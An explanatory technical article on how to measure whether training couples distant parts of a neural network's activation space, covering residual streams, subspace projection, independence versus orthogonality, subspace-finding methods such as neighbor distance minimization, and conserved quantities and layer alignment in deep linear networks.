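# Measuring whether training couples distant parts of a neural network's activation space

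## Activations, subspaces and the paths that connect them

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored parameters (the weights), and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the final output is good enough, without specifying what the activations in between should look like. For a language model, a good output is one that predicts the next piece of text.

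Researchers who study these intermediate activations tend to divide them into parts, such as different layers or different groups of directions within a layer. Two parts are coupled when they depend on each other in some way. A network's design guarantees some coupling before training. It is harder to determine how much coupling training adds, particularly between distant parts, and stating that question precisely requires some vocabulary, mostly from linear algebra.

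### The residual stream

A vector is a list of *d* numbers that represents a point in *d*-dimensional space. A layer's activation space contains all the values its activations can take. Almost all large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep one vector per token at every layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has *d* = 768 (Wang, 2026, *The Communication Map of a Transformer*), so a twenty-token sentence gives twenty points in a 768-dimensional space at each layer. Large language models usually have anywhere from 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*).

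A transformer layer has two components. Attention gathers information from other tokens, usually only the earlier ones, and brings a weighted mixture of it to the current token. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately: it expands the vector into a wider one, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to width *d*. Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it:

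```
h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output
```

The vector h(l) is the input to layer *l*. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes the common "prenorm" design, in which the layer normalises a copy of h(l), runs attention on the copy, and adds the result to h(l). The layer then repeats these steps on the sum, with the MLP in place of attention, so the MLP's input includes what attention just added. Normalising rescales the vector to a standard size, so each number that attention or the MLP reads depends on all the others in the vector, even in an untrained network.

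This running sum is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that Jurafsky and Martin trace to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector (its embedding) plus everything that earlier attention and MLP components have added. Whatever layer 2 adds is still in the sum at layer 30, unless a component in between has added its negative. The contribution of a single layer is h(l+1) − h(l).

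### Subspaces and projection

A subspace of activation space is a set of vectors that is closed under addition and scaling, so adding two vectors in the set or scaling one gives another vector in the set. In three dimensions, the plane containing the *x* and *y* axes is a subspace, and so is the *z* axis. For example, the activation h = (3, 1, 2) has the projection (3, 1, 0) onto the plane, which keeps the *x* and *y* coordinates and sets *z* to zero. Its projection onto the *z* axis is (0, 0, 2). The two projections add up to h.

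Subspaces need not follow the axes. For example, the line through the origin in the direction (1, 1, 0) is a subspace. The projection of h onto that line is (2, 2, 0), and the remainder, (1, −1, 2), is perpendicular to the line. To project onto a subspace in general, we choose perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it and make them the columns of a matrix B. Then Bᵀh gives the coordinates of h inside the subspace, and BBᵀh gives the projection as a vector in the full space.

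Real models use subspaces of this kind because their components are narrower than the stream. Attention consists of several heads in parallel. According to Jurafsky and Martin, each head in the original transformer reduced its result to 64 numbers before projecting it back into the 512-dimensional stream, so everything such a head adds lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. The subspaces that matter can be much smaller. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of how layers in two language models pass information along, describes early layers writing features into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

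### Orthogonal does not mean independent

Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, or equivalently when their dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) is zero. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one is orthogonal to every direction in the other. Adding a vector in one subspace then leaves the projection onto the other unchanged. Csordás and colleagues interpret a layer's contribution as writing something new if it is orthogonal to the stream, and as erasing something if it points against the stream. They warn that this interpretation is only rough, because models probably pack more features into the stream than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all be orthogonal.

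Orthogonality is a property of directions, so the values that activations take along orthogonal directions can still depend on each other. Suppose that every activation a layer produces has the form (t, s, t). The *x* and *z* axes are orthogonal, but their values are always equal, so anyone who knows one knows the other. If someone sets the *x* value to zero to remove *t* from the model, a later component can still read *t* from *z*.

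*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that neither orthogonality nor statistical independence implies the other. Its example of orthogonality without independence uses points spread evenly over a sphere. The axes are orthogonal, but a point far out along one axis can't also be far out along the others. Activations of the form (a, b − a), where *a* and *b* are independent, show independence without orthogonality. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are only 45 degrees apart, but projecting onto them recovers *a* and *b* (up to a constant factor).

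In the (t, s, t) example, the dependence between the first and third coordinates is partly a result of the choice of axes. If we measure along (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) instead, the first coordinate carries all of *t* and the second is always zero, so the dependence disappears. But some dependence remains under every such rotation. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle within a two-dimensional plane. In an idealised version with seven evenly spaced points, the two coordinates have a linear correlation of exactly zero, yet fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, however the axes are rotated. Engels and colleagues measure this dependence by estimating the mutual information between the two coordinates (roughly,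 how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) at many rotations and taking the minimum. A later paper, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), disputes that the parts of the circle between neighbouring days represent anything, but the dependence requires only the seven points.

Researchers who want independent subspaces therefore have to search for them. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, train a rotation of activation space to make the orthogonal blocks of the rotated space as independent as possible. They merge any two blocks whose mutual information stays above a threshold. The need for this merging step suggests that orthogonality alone does not make subspaces independent.

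### The Jacobian and its singular vectors

So far the dependence has been between values inside one layer. Between layers there is also the question of how a change in the input moves the output, and for that the basic tool is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. Take a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs, f(x, y) = (2x + 2y, xy). Its Jacobian has one row per output and one column per input:

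```
J = [ 2   2 ]        at (x, y) = (−1, 1):    J = [ 2   2 ]
    [ y   x ]                                    [ 1  −1 ]
```

Multiplying J by a small change in the input gives a linear approximation of the change in the output. If the input moves from (−1, 1) by (0.1, 0.1), the predicted change is (0.4, 0) and the true change is (0.4, 0.01).

For any matrix, singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular input directions that the matrix sends to perpendicular output directions, and the factor by which it stretches each. In the example, J sends (1, 1) to (4, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, 2). Both input vectors have length √2, so the stretch factors, called singular values, are 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. Scaled to length 1, the input directions are the right singular vectors and the output directions are the left singular vectors. The decomposition is written J = USVᵀ, where V holds the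 input directions, S the singular values and U the output directions. The first pair is the "top" one because a change along (1, 1) has twice the effect of an equal change along (1, −1).

All of this holds only at one input. At (1, 1), the rows of the same Jacobian are (2, 2) and (1, 1), so it sends (1, −1) to zero, and a small change in that direction now has no effect to first order. Jacobian measurements on a real model therefore always depend on the text used. But a weight matrix is the same for every input, so we can take its SVD without running the model to see which directions a component can read or write.

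For transformers, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compute the Jacobian only of what a layer adds and leave out the part of the stream that passes straight through. With that part put back, the derivative of h(l+1) with respect to h(l) is I + J, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Across several layers these factors multiply. If one follows a single token and ignores the traffic between tokens, ten layers give

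```
(I + J10)(I + J9) ... (I + J1)
```

and multiplying out the brackets gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms. Each is a path from the first layer's input to the last layer's output, going through some layers and around the others. One of them is I alone, the path around everything. Distant layers in a transformer are never cut off from each other, trained or not, which is why a bare finding that an early layer and a late one are related says very little about training.

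### What training can and cannot change

Before training, a program fills the weights with random numbers, and this starting state is called the initialisation. Training then changes the embeddings and the matrices inside attention and the MLPs. It doesn't change the width of the stream, the number of layers and heads, which component feeds which, or the rule that outputs add to the stream. The normalisation formula also stays fixed, although Jurafsky and Martin point out that standard layer normalisation includes a gain and an offset that training does adjust.

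The fixed parts have measurable effects before training begins. Csordás and colleagues observe that at initialisation every attention and MLP output has the same expected size, because each component receives a normalised input. The stream grows as these outputs are added to it, so later layers change it proportionally less. Training can compensate by enlarging the weights in later layers, but most training recipes include weight decay, which counteracts this by penalising large weights.

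Training can determine which of the available paths carry a substantial signal. In Wang's account, an earlier component can directly influence a later one when the directions it writes to align with the directions the later one reads from. In a randomly initialised model, this alignment is at chance level, so any systematic departure from chance must come from learning. Researchers can follow the change during training when developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved along the way. Aubry and colleagues use checkpoints of two Pythia models, from step 128 to step 143,000.

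### Working on one part at a time

The question matters in practice because much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these models, involves working on one part and leaving the rest alone. For example, ROME, a well-known method for editing a stored fact, finds the MLP layer that seems to hold the fact and changes one weight matrix there. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that ROME and its successor MEMIT substantially damaged the general abilities of the models they edited, and that newer methods have largely reduced this damage by using low-dimensional structure in activation space. These results are consistent with stored facts sharing directions with other things, but unevenly enough that a careful editor can find directions with less overlap. In a small numerical example in *Superposition Without Interference?*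 (2026), changing one feature had a result closer to the intended one when the feature directions overlapped less. Reducing this geometric overlap would not remove a dependence between the values themselves, as the (t, s, t) case shows.

Monitoring relies on a similar assumption. A common monitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect, say, malicious intent from one layer's activations. If the direction it has learned is only correlated with the one that matters, the probe will work until it is applied to text where the two aren't correlated. Barez and colleagues report that monitors can degrade badly when the inputs change. Coupling that holds on only some inputs would produce that result, but so could other things.

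Coupling also complicates explanations of a model's behavior. A researcher may find a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. They add that locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over it, partly because of the hydra effect, in which later layers make up for a disabled component. If two distant parts always carry the same value, an edit has to change both, but a monitor can watch whichever is easier to reach, so coupling is not necessarily a defect.

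## Stating the claim: which parts, how far apart, and coupled in what sense

Testing whether training couples distant parts of a network requires specifying the parts, the distance between them and the kind of coupling. The answer depends on each choice. For example, the same two subspaces can be tightly coupled in one sense and completely uncoupled in another.

### Four meanings of "coupled"

Take two parts of a network, A and B, each a subspace at some layer. A researcher who calls them coupled may mean any of four things:

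- statistical dependence: knowing the activations in A tells something about the activations in B on the same input
- similar representation: A and B arrange inputs alike, so sentences that lie close together in A also lie close together in B
- a channel in the weights: a component that writes to B has weights that read from the directions of A
- causal influence: changing the activations in A changes the activations in B

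Claims about similar representation and claims about weight channels are both geometric. The four kinds of coupling often occur together, but in simple cases some occur without others, so measuring one does not show that another is present.

Suppose A, at layer 3, records which token the model is reading. At layer 10, another component copies the same information into B directly from the token's embedding, which the stream still carries. The activations in A and B are dependent, since anyone who knows the one in A can work out the one in B. But A does not influence B: overwriting A with the value for a different token leaves B unchanged, because both are copies of the input.

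A similar case could arise in many dimensions of a real model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction "causally disconnected" if activations along it differ between two prompts but don't affect anything later in the model. They give the inner layer of an MLP as a place where such directions exist. In GPT-2 small, this layer has 3,072 values, which the next matrix reduces to 768. Any matrix of that shape sends at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, so an activation can vary with the text in all of those dimensions without affecting the output.

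Dependence doesn't guarantee similar representation either. If A holds a number *t* between −1 and 1 and B holds *t*², then A determines B completely. Yet the inputs at −1 and 1, which are as far apart as possible in A, share the same point in B. If B arranges the inputs just as A does, however, B must depend on A, because an input's place in A gives its place in B.

The weights may connect A to B even if no signal ever passes between them. For example, an MLP neuron could have input weights that line up perfectly with A and output weights that point into B, but an offset so negative that no real text ever switches it on. An analysis of the weight matrices alone would show a strong connection. Makelov and colleagues describe a related case, the "dormant" direction, which could change the output but takes nearly the same value on the two prompts being compared. Copying its value from one prompt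 to the other changes almost nothing, while pushing it to an unusual value may change the output a lot. Anyone claiming causal influence therefore has to specify which changes in value count.

A layer can also influence a later one without a direct channel. For example, layer 3 may write only in directions that layer 20 does not read, but still affect layer 20 through an MLP at layer 10 that reads those directions and writes in ones that layer 20 does read.

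One part of a network can influence another without being correlated with it, as when A gates B. Let *s* be a signal that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, let A hold a gate *g* that is independent of *s*, and let B hold the product *g* × *s*. If *g* is 0 or 1, A switches B off and on. The linear correlation between A and B is zero, but they are dependent, since B is 0 exactly when *g* is 0. If *g* is −1 or 1 instead, A and B are statistically independent, because B is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever A is. Yet flipping A still flips B on every input. Someone looking at recorded activations can see this relationship only if they also know *s*.

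### Distance in depth and distance in direction

Distance in depth is the number of layers between two parts. It has no natural threshold for calling them distant, since ten layers is most of GPT-2 small but only about a tenth of a 96-layer model. Reporting how coupling changes with this distance is more informative than picking a cut-off.

The residual stream complicates this measure because it carries content from layer to layer. Much of the dependence between a subspace at layer 5 and the same subspace at layer 15 may come from content that was carried forward unchanged. Comparing only what each of the two layers added removes this overlap, but it doesn't remove dependence that arises because both layers respond to the same token.

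Distance in direction is an angle. For two subspaces, the strictest measure is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Engels and colleagues use this idea to define approximate orthogonality. They call two subspaces δ-orthogonal if the dot product of any unit vector in one with any unit vector in the other is at most δ in absolute value. When δ = 0, the subspaces are exactly orthogonal, which is as far apart in direction as they can be.

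Large angles are common by chance in high dimensions. Two random unit vectors in a 768-dimensional space typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.036 (1/√768), which puts them roughly 88 degrees apart. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of the same space usually contain a pair of directions, one from each, that are only about 56 degrees apart, because each subspace contains many directions. Someone who found that angle between the output subspaces of two attention heads might mistake it for learned overlap, even though random weights would give about the same angle.

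Distance in depth and the angle between subspaces can vary independently. The residual stream uses the same axes at every layer, so the angle between a subspace at layer 2 and one at layer 20 is meaningful. Two subspaces can be 18 layers apart and identical in direction, or in the same layer and orthogonal. The inner activations of two different MLPs share no axes, so only their distance in depth is meaningful.

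### Choosing the subspaces

The easiest subspaces to use are blocks of stored coordinates, such as coordinates 1 to 64 and 65 to 128 of each vector. This is reasonable inside an MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. In the residual stream, the design gives little reason to prefer the stored axes. When Huang and Hahn tested how well different partitions of GPT-2's stream isolate single pieces of information, blocks of stored coordinates scored no better than blocks of a random rotation. But they estimated that the stored coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, already formed many nearly independent blocks, so the stored axes are worth checking in each model.

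Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) uses PCA in stages. The method first removes the part of each activation that lies along the model's own prediction direction, then takes the main principal components of the remainder, and then repeats the PCA on what is left. The resulting parts are exactly orthogonal. But principal components are also uncorrelated on the data that produced them, for any model, so a researcher who splits a layer this way learns nothing about the model from finding no linear correlation between the blocks on that data.

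With labels, researchers can look for the directions that carry a known quantity. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on artificial tokens, each of which combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Real text rarely has such complete labels, but here the true state of each process was known, so a linear regression from the residual stream to each state could locate its subspace. After training, the subspaces were orthogonal to one another, a structure that was absent at initialisation.

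Another supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a subspace for its effect on the output. Copying the subspace's value from one input into a second should make the model answer as if it had received the first. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the size of the learned effect depends on the training objective. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction trained with the usual objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Across fourteen models, an objective that targeted the whole-state effect brought the learned effect close to that level. A direction selected for strong influence will therefore exaggerate the influence it normally has in the model.

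Subspaces can also come from the weights. In GPT-2 small, each attention head's output matrix determines the 64 dimensions it can write to, and its query, key and value matrices determine what it can read. These subspaces aren't estimated from a sample of text, so they can't overfit to one. But they overlap, because the model has 144 heads, and 144 subspaces of 64 dimensions can't all be orthogonal in a 768-dimensional space.

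Finally, a method can learn a partition from activations without labels. Engels and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from only a few of them. They group directions that point in similar ways and treat the span of each group as a candidate subspace. They found the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 this way, and the circle's two axes shared at least 0.95 bits of mutual information at every rotation they tried.

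### Neighbor distance minimization

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM), Huang and Hahn's method for finding independent subspaces (ICLR 2026), is based on the assumption that features form mutually exclusive groups. For example, features for different previous tokens form a group because the previous token may be "the" or "under", but not both. A model can give features in the same group overlapping directions with little interference. Features from different groups often occur together and would interfere if they overlapped, so Huang and Hahn expect each group to occupy its own subspace, roughly orthogonal to the others.

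For GPT-2 small, with the settings that worked best, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect activations from one layer and multiply them by a rotation matrix R, which starts as the identity. Split the 768 rotated coordinates into 24 blocks of 32.
2. For each activation in a batch, and separately within each block, find the nearest neighbour among about 410,000 other activations.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent to make these distances smaller on average, while keeping it orthogonal so that it cannot simply shrink the space.
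4. After 20,000 steps, and every 8,000 steps from then on, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. If the result is above 0.04, merge the pair, starting with the highest scores and merging at most an eighth as many pairs as there are blocks. Then continue training R with the larger blocks.
5. Stop when no pair is above the threshold.

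A three-dimensional example illustrates why small distances should produce independent blocks. Suppose each activation is the sum of two arrows of varying length, one along any of three fixed directions in the *xy* plane and the other along the *z* axis. The points fall on three lines when projected onto the *xy* plane, so each has a close neighbour. Projecting them onto the *xz* plane mixes the two groups of arrows and spreads the points over the whole plane, so neighbours are further apart. Shorter distances therefore favour the split that keeps the groups separate.

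A more general argument uses entropy, which measures how spread out a variable's values are. The total dependence among the blocks, called total correlation, is

```
H(block 1) + H(block 2) + ... + H(block S) − H(whole activation)
```

where H is entropy. Rotating the space leaves the last term unchanged. If a rotation reduces the entropy of the individual blocks, it must reduce their total correlation by the same amount. Nearest-neighbour distance stands in for entropy here, but only loosely: the standard estimator averages the logarithms of the distances, while NDM averages the distances themselves, because the logarithm didn't help in early trials.

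Huang and Hahn first tried NDM on a toy model whose features they knew. The model learned to compress 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions and reconstruct them. On each input, each group had one active feature with probability 0.75 and none otherwise. The trained model placed the two groups in orthogonal subspaces. NDM started with six two-dimensional blocks and ended with two six-dimensional blocks, each of which depended almost entirely on one group. In larger toy models, with 160 and 400 features, NDM came close to the correct partition but sometimes got stuck.

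No such answer key exists for GPT-2, so Huang and Hahn used five tests based on mechanisms that earlier researchers had worked out. In one, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. They replaced the activation in one subspace with its value from the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year, then measured how much the total probability of the valid answers fell. Replacing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered it by 29.7 percentage points. The largest drop among the other twelve subspaces was 5.4 points.

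They summarise this concentration with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and near 1 when one subspace has nearly all the effect. A single large subspace could have nearly all the effect simply because it contains nearly everything, so they also compute the coefficient per dimension and per unit of variance. NDM averaged 0.71 over the five tests and all three versions of the coefficient. The random rotation averaged 0.21, the better of two PCA partitions 0.38, and the strongest baseline, subspaces built from clusters of sparse autoencoder features, 0.56.

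The 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same five tests. Scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across the settings, but 22 of the 24 beat the baseline's 0.56, which was also the best of several settings, so selection probably doesn't explain the advantage over the baseline. That advantage is in gathering a piece of information into one subspace, however, and a partition could do that well even if its subspaces still depended on each other.

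### When the choice of subspaces decides the result

NDM merges dependent blocks until none remain above its threshold, so low mutual information between the final subspaces mostly reflects the stopping rule. It also doesn't show that the subspaces are independent. For two 32-dimensional subspaces, a threshold of 0.04 per dimension allows 2.56 nats of mutual information, assuming the estimates are in nats, the estimator's usual unit. That is enough to pick out one of about thirteen equally likely options. Estimates in so many dimensions are also unreliable.

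Fitting and measuring on the same activations makes the problem worse. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, enough to fit accidental patterns in a finite sample. The minimum precaution is to learn the subspaces from one set of texts and measure their dependence on another. The kind of text also matters. The score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when Huang and Hahn learned the partition from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, instead of the more varied MiniPile.

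Testing on held-out data corrects only for chance patterns in the data used for the search, not for the effect of having searched for a particular property. Tanyel and Ayvaz still found exaggerated effects on pairs of inputs that had not been used to train the direction. A comparison between a trained and an untrained network should therefore repeat the whole search in each, with the same texts and settings. If a researcher learned the partition only in the trained network and reused it in the untrained one, the trained network would look less coupled for that reason alone.

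It also helps to choose the subspaces by a different criterion from the one used to test them. For example, the output subspaces of attention heads are defined by the weights, so choosing them doesn't force their activations to be dependent or independent.

### Structure that the model does not use

Some interpretability researchers object more fundamentally to all methods that study one layer's activations in isolation, because activations can have structure that the model doesn't use. Suppose a network processes two numbers, *x* and *y*, separately, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations will then show a strong dependence between *x* and *y*, although no computation in the network relies on it. Text contains many such relationships. For example, Huang and Hahn avoided testing whether NDM separates a city's country from its continent, because geography ties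 each country to a continent and the method might merge the two.

Even when a model uses the information, its activations may not show how the model divides it up. For example, a layer might represent red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Later layers might read colour and shape separately or treat "red square" as a single item, and the activations could be the same in both cases. A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn the four combinations, because then only one feature is active at a time. NDM would tend to separate colour from shape if the two were independent in the data. Each method's bias would therefore determine the result, without any evidence from the later layers.

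Some structure in the activations is left over from the computation itself. Ten neurons can jointly approximate *x*² while the next layer depends on only one weighted combination of their outputs. The activations also vary in other directions, and the activations alone don't show which direction affects the next layer. Looking for independent directions doesn't solve this problem. Huang and Hahn describe a plane in which activations vary along one axis without affecting anything, while changes along the other axis would have an effect but never occur. NDM would correctly separate the two axes, even though neither plays a part in the model's normal behaviour.

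Intervening on the subspace, by changing it and checking whether the output changes, exposes directions that have no effect. It is less good at distinguishing a direction the model uses from one that is merely close to it, because changing either affects the output.

Others defend the activation-based methods as translations. They argue that knowing a layer represents "red" and "square" is useful even if the model stores "red square" as one item, and that a researcher can still find the effect of redness by adding up the downstream effects of the combinations. Critics answer that the same defence would cover the raw coordinates, which also contain everything the model represents. They add that the hard part, finding out which combinations the later layers use, would still remain to be done.

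A more constructive reply is to use information from later layers. In the *x*² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations always points along the one direction that matters, so PCA on the gradients finds it. Looking at the activations of two layers together helps less. If an MLP only rotates the curve in the first example, the curve reaches the next layer intact and looks just as meaningful there. All of these examples are toys, so they show that the problem is possible but not how common it is in large language models.

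The objection affects some claims about coupling more than others. If two subspaces are statistically dependent when measured on a given body of text, that remains true whether or not the model uses the dependence. But the dependence does not by itself show that one subspace influences the other, or that training created the dependence.

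## Why gradient descent would couple some parts and separate others

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. In networks simple enough to analyse, this couples layers in ways that can be derived algebraically, even though the training rule has no explicit term for coupling. In small transformers, training seems to push different directions within a layer apart. These results suggest what to look for in larger models.

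### A quantity that training cannot change

The simplest case is a deep linear network, a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Its output for an input x is W(L) ... W(2)W(1)x. The matrices multiply into a single matrix P, so depth adds nothing to what the network can compute. Depth does affect training, because the gradient for each matrix depends on all the others. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to P, the chain rule gives

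```
∂Loss/∂W(k) = [W(L) ... W(k+1)]ᵀ G [W(k−1) ... W(1)]ᵀ
```

The layers above W(k) appear on the left and the layers below it on the right. Multiplying the gradient for W(k+1) by W(k+1)ᵀ on the left gives the same result as multiplying the gradient for W(k) by W(k)ᵀ on the right:

```
W(k+1)ᵀ ∂Loss/∂W(k+1)  =  [W(L) ... W(k+1)]ᵀ G [W(k) ... W(1)]ᵀ  =  ∂Loss/∂W(k) W(k)ᵀ
```

Now suppose that training takes infinitely small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, so that each matrix changes at a rate of minus its gradient. By the product rule, W(k+1)ᵀW(k+1) changes at minus the left-hand side plus its transpose, and W(k)W(k)ᵀ changes at minus the right-hand side plus its transpose. These rates are equal, so

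```
W(k+1)ᵀW(k+1) − W(k)W(k)ᵀ  =  constant
```

The derivation follows *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018), which takes the identity from earlier work. The identity holds for any differentiable loss that depends on the weights only through their product.

The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, a and b. For an input of 1 the output is ab, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Under gradient flow, a changes at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). Both a² and b² therefore change at the rate 2ab(1 − ab), so a² − b² keeps its starting value. If a starts at 0.1 and b at 0, that value is 0.01. Infinitely many pairs solve ab = 1, including a = 10 and b = 0.1, but the only positive pair that also satisfies a² − b² = 0.01 is a ≈ 1.0025 and b ≈ 0.9975. The two weights end up nearly equal, even though the loss depends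 only on their product.

This depends on a and b starting small. If a starts at 3 and b at 0, a² − b² stays at 9, and training ends near a = 3.02 and b = 0.33.

### Distant layers share sizes, neighbours share directions

For matrices, adding up the diagonal entries of the identity reduces each layer to one number, its squared norm (the sum of its squared weights). The difference between the squared norms of two neighbouring layers therefore stays constant during training. Adding these equations along the stack extends the result to any two layers, so if the squared norm of layer 1 grows by 7, so does that of layer 50.

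The full identity also constrains directions, but only between adjacent layers. When the starting weights are small enough to neglect, it becomes W(k+1)ᵀW(k+1) = W(k)W(k)ᵀ. The eigenvectors of the first matrix are the right singular vectors of W(k+1), the directions that layer k+1 reads from. The eigenvectors of the second are the left singular vectors of W(k), the directions that layer k writes to. Since the two matrices are equal, layer k+1 reads most strongly from the direction that layer k writes to most strongly.

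In their survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Wendin and Altafini (2025) call a network "0-balanced" when the constant is zero for every pair of neighbouring layers. All the layers of such a network have the same non-zero singular values. For example, if a 0-balanced network with three layers learns an overall map with singular values 8 and 1, each layer ends up with singular values 2 and 1.

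No comparable result exists for the directions of layers 1 and 50, because layer 1 writes into one hidden layer and layer 50 reads from another, and those hidden layers share no axes for measuring an angle. Layers 1 and 50 are connected only through the chain of aligned neighbours between them.

Correlations between activations would not reveal this kind of coupling, because in a linear network the activations at layer 50 are an exact linear function of those at layer 1 both before and after training. Training changes which directions the layers amplify, and that change is visible in the weights.

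### The alignment theorem

Ji and Telgarsky prove that neighbouring layers align in the limit of long training, under these assumptions:

- The network has a single output and sorts inputs into two classes that a linear function can separate perfectly.
- The loss is smooth. It falls steadily towards zero as the output becomes more confidently right, and grows without limit as it becomes more confidently wrong. The standard logistic loss qualifies.
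- At the start, the gradient is not zero and the loss is no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero.

Under gradient flow, the loss then approaches zero and the norm of every layer grows without limit. Each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix, which has a single input direction and a single output direction. Layer k's output direction and layer k+1's input direction become parallel, up to sign. The same holds for gradient descent with the logistic loss if the step size shrinks suitably.

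The result depends on the network having a single output. The last matrix therefore has only one row, so it responds to only one direction in its input. Because of the conserved quantity, the matrix below it can produce output only along that direction, apart from a remainder whose size depends on the starting weights. The same reasoning applies to each earlier matrix. The remainder stays bounded while the weights grow, so it eventually becomes negligible.

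Ji and Telgarsky also give a bound that holds throughout training. The squared cosine of the angle between the two directions is at least 1 − c/s², where s is the largest singular value of the upper layer and c depends only on the starting weights. With c = 3, an s² of 100 guarantees an angle of at most about 10 degrees, but an s² of 3 guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees close alignment only once the weights have far outgrown their starting values, and a network that fits its data without much growth may not be aligned. It also gives no rate, so it doesn't predict how aligned a network will be when a developer stops training.

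In one demonstration, a three-layer linear network was trained to separate two circles of points. As the points passed through the trained layers, the circles flattened towards a line.

### Alignment does not always last

With several outputs, the last matrix can depend on several directions in its input, so the argument no longer implies that every layer tends towards rank one. Alignment then means that all of each layer's right singular vectors match the left singular vectors of the layer below. In *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020) studied when a network that starts out aligned can stay aligned, with the singular vectors of its inner layers fixed, until it fits the data. For squared loss and at least three layers of equal width, they proved that this is possible only for special data. There must be rotations or reflections U and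 V that make both UᵀYXᵀV and VᵀXXᵀV diagonal, where the columns of X are the inputs and those of Y are the targets.

The task of reproducing the input meets this condition, but most tasks don't. In the paper's experiments, networks that started in alignment lost it when trained to classify 256 images of handwritten digits, both with squared loss and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If a network has a single output and training can bring its loss to zero, there is always some aligned start from which it stays aligned.

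Restricting the layers makes alignment even harder. A convolutional layer has few free parameters because it applies the same small filter across the whole image. Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed that a linear network with 3 × 3 filters cannot be aligned and also perfectly reproduce 16 or more generic images of 4 × 4 pixels, except in the trivial case where every layer only rescales its input.

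Wendin and Altafini agree that gradient flow does not preserve alignment in general, but they show that it does preserve 0-balance and that a 0-balanced network is aligned at every moment. This is compatible with the 2020 result because that result requires the inner singular vectors to stay fixed, while in a 0-balanced network the singular vectors of neighbouring layers can turn together.

Without balance, the conserved quantity can break the alignment between neighbouring layers. It is a fixed matrix, and if its eigenvalues are all different, the singular vectors that aligned neighbours share must match its eigenvectors. If fitting the data requires those singular vectors to turn, they cannot turn together without changing the conserved matrix, so the layers lose their alignment.

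Weight decay instead brings the layers closer to balance. In Wendin and Altafini's equations, it subtracts γ times each matrix from that matrix's rate of change, so the quantity that is conserved without weight decay shrinks in proportion to e^(−2γt), where t is time. But weight decay also prevents the unlimited growth that Ji and Telgarsky's theorem relies on.

### What fails to carry over

Real transformers violate the assumptions in several ways, starting with the training algorithm. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. In the extreme case where this makes all weights move at the same speed, the two-weight example preserves a − b instead of a² − b². Training ends near a = 1.051 and b = 0.951, so the weights still end up similar, but a² − b² has grown from 0.01 to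 0.20.

Nonlinear functions remove more of the structure. The common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, at least in a network without offsets. This symmetry preserves the difference between the unit's total squared incoming and outgoing weights, so the norms of distant layers remain tied. The tie between directions relies on being able to rotate a hidden layer without changing the output, which a ReLU prevents because it acts on each coordinate separately. GPT-2 uses a smooth function called GELU, which lacks even the scaling symmetry.

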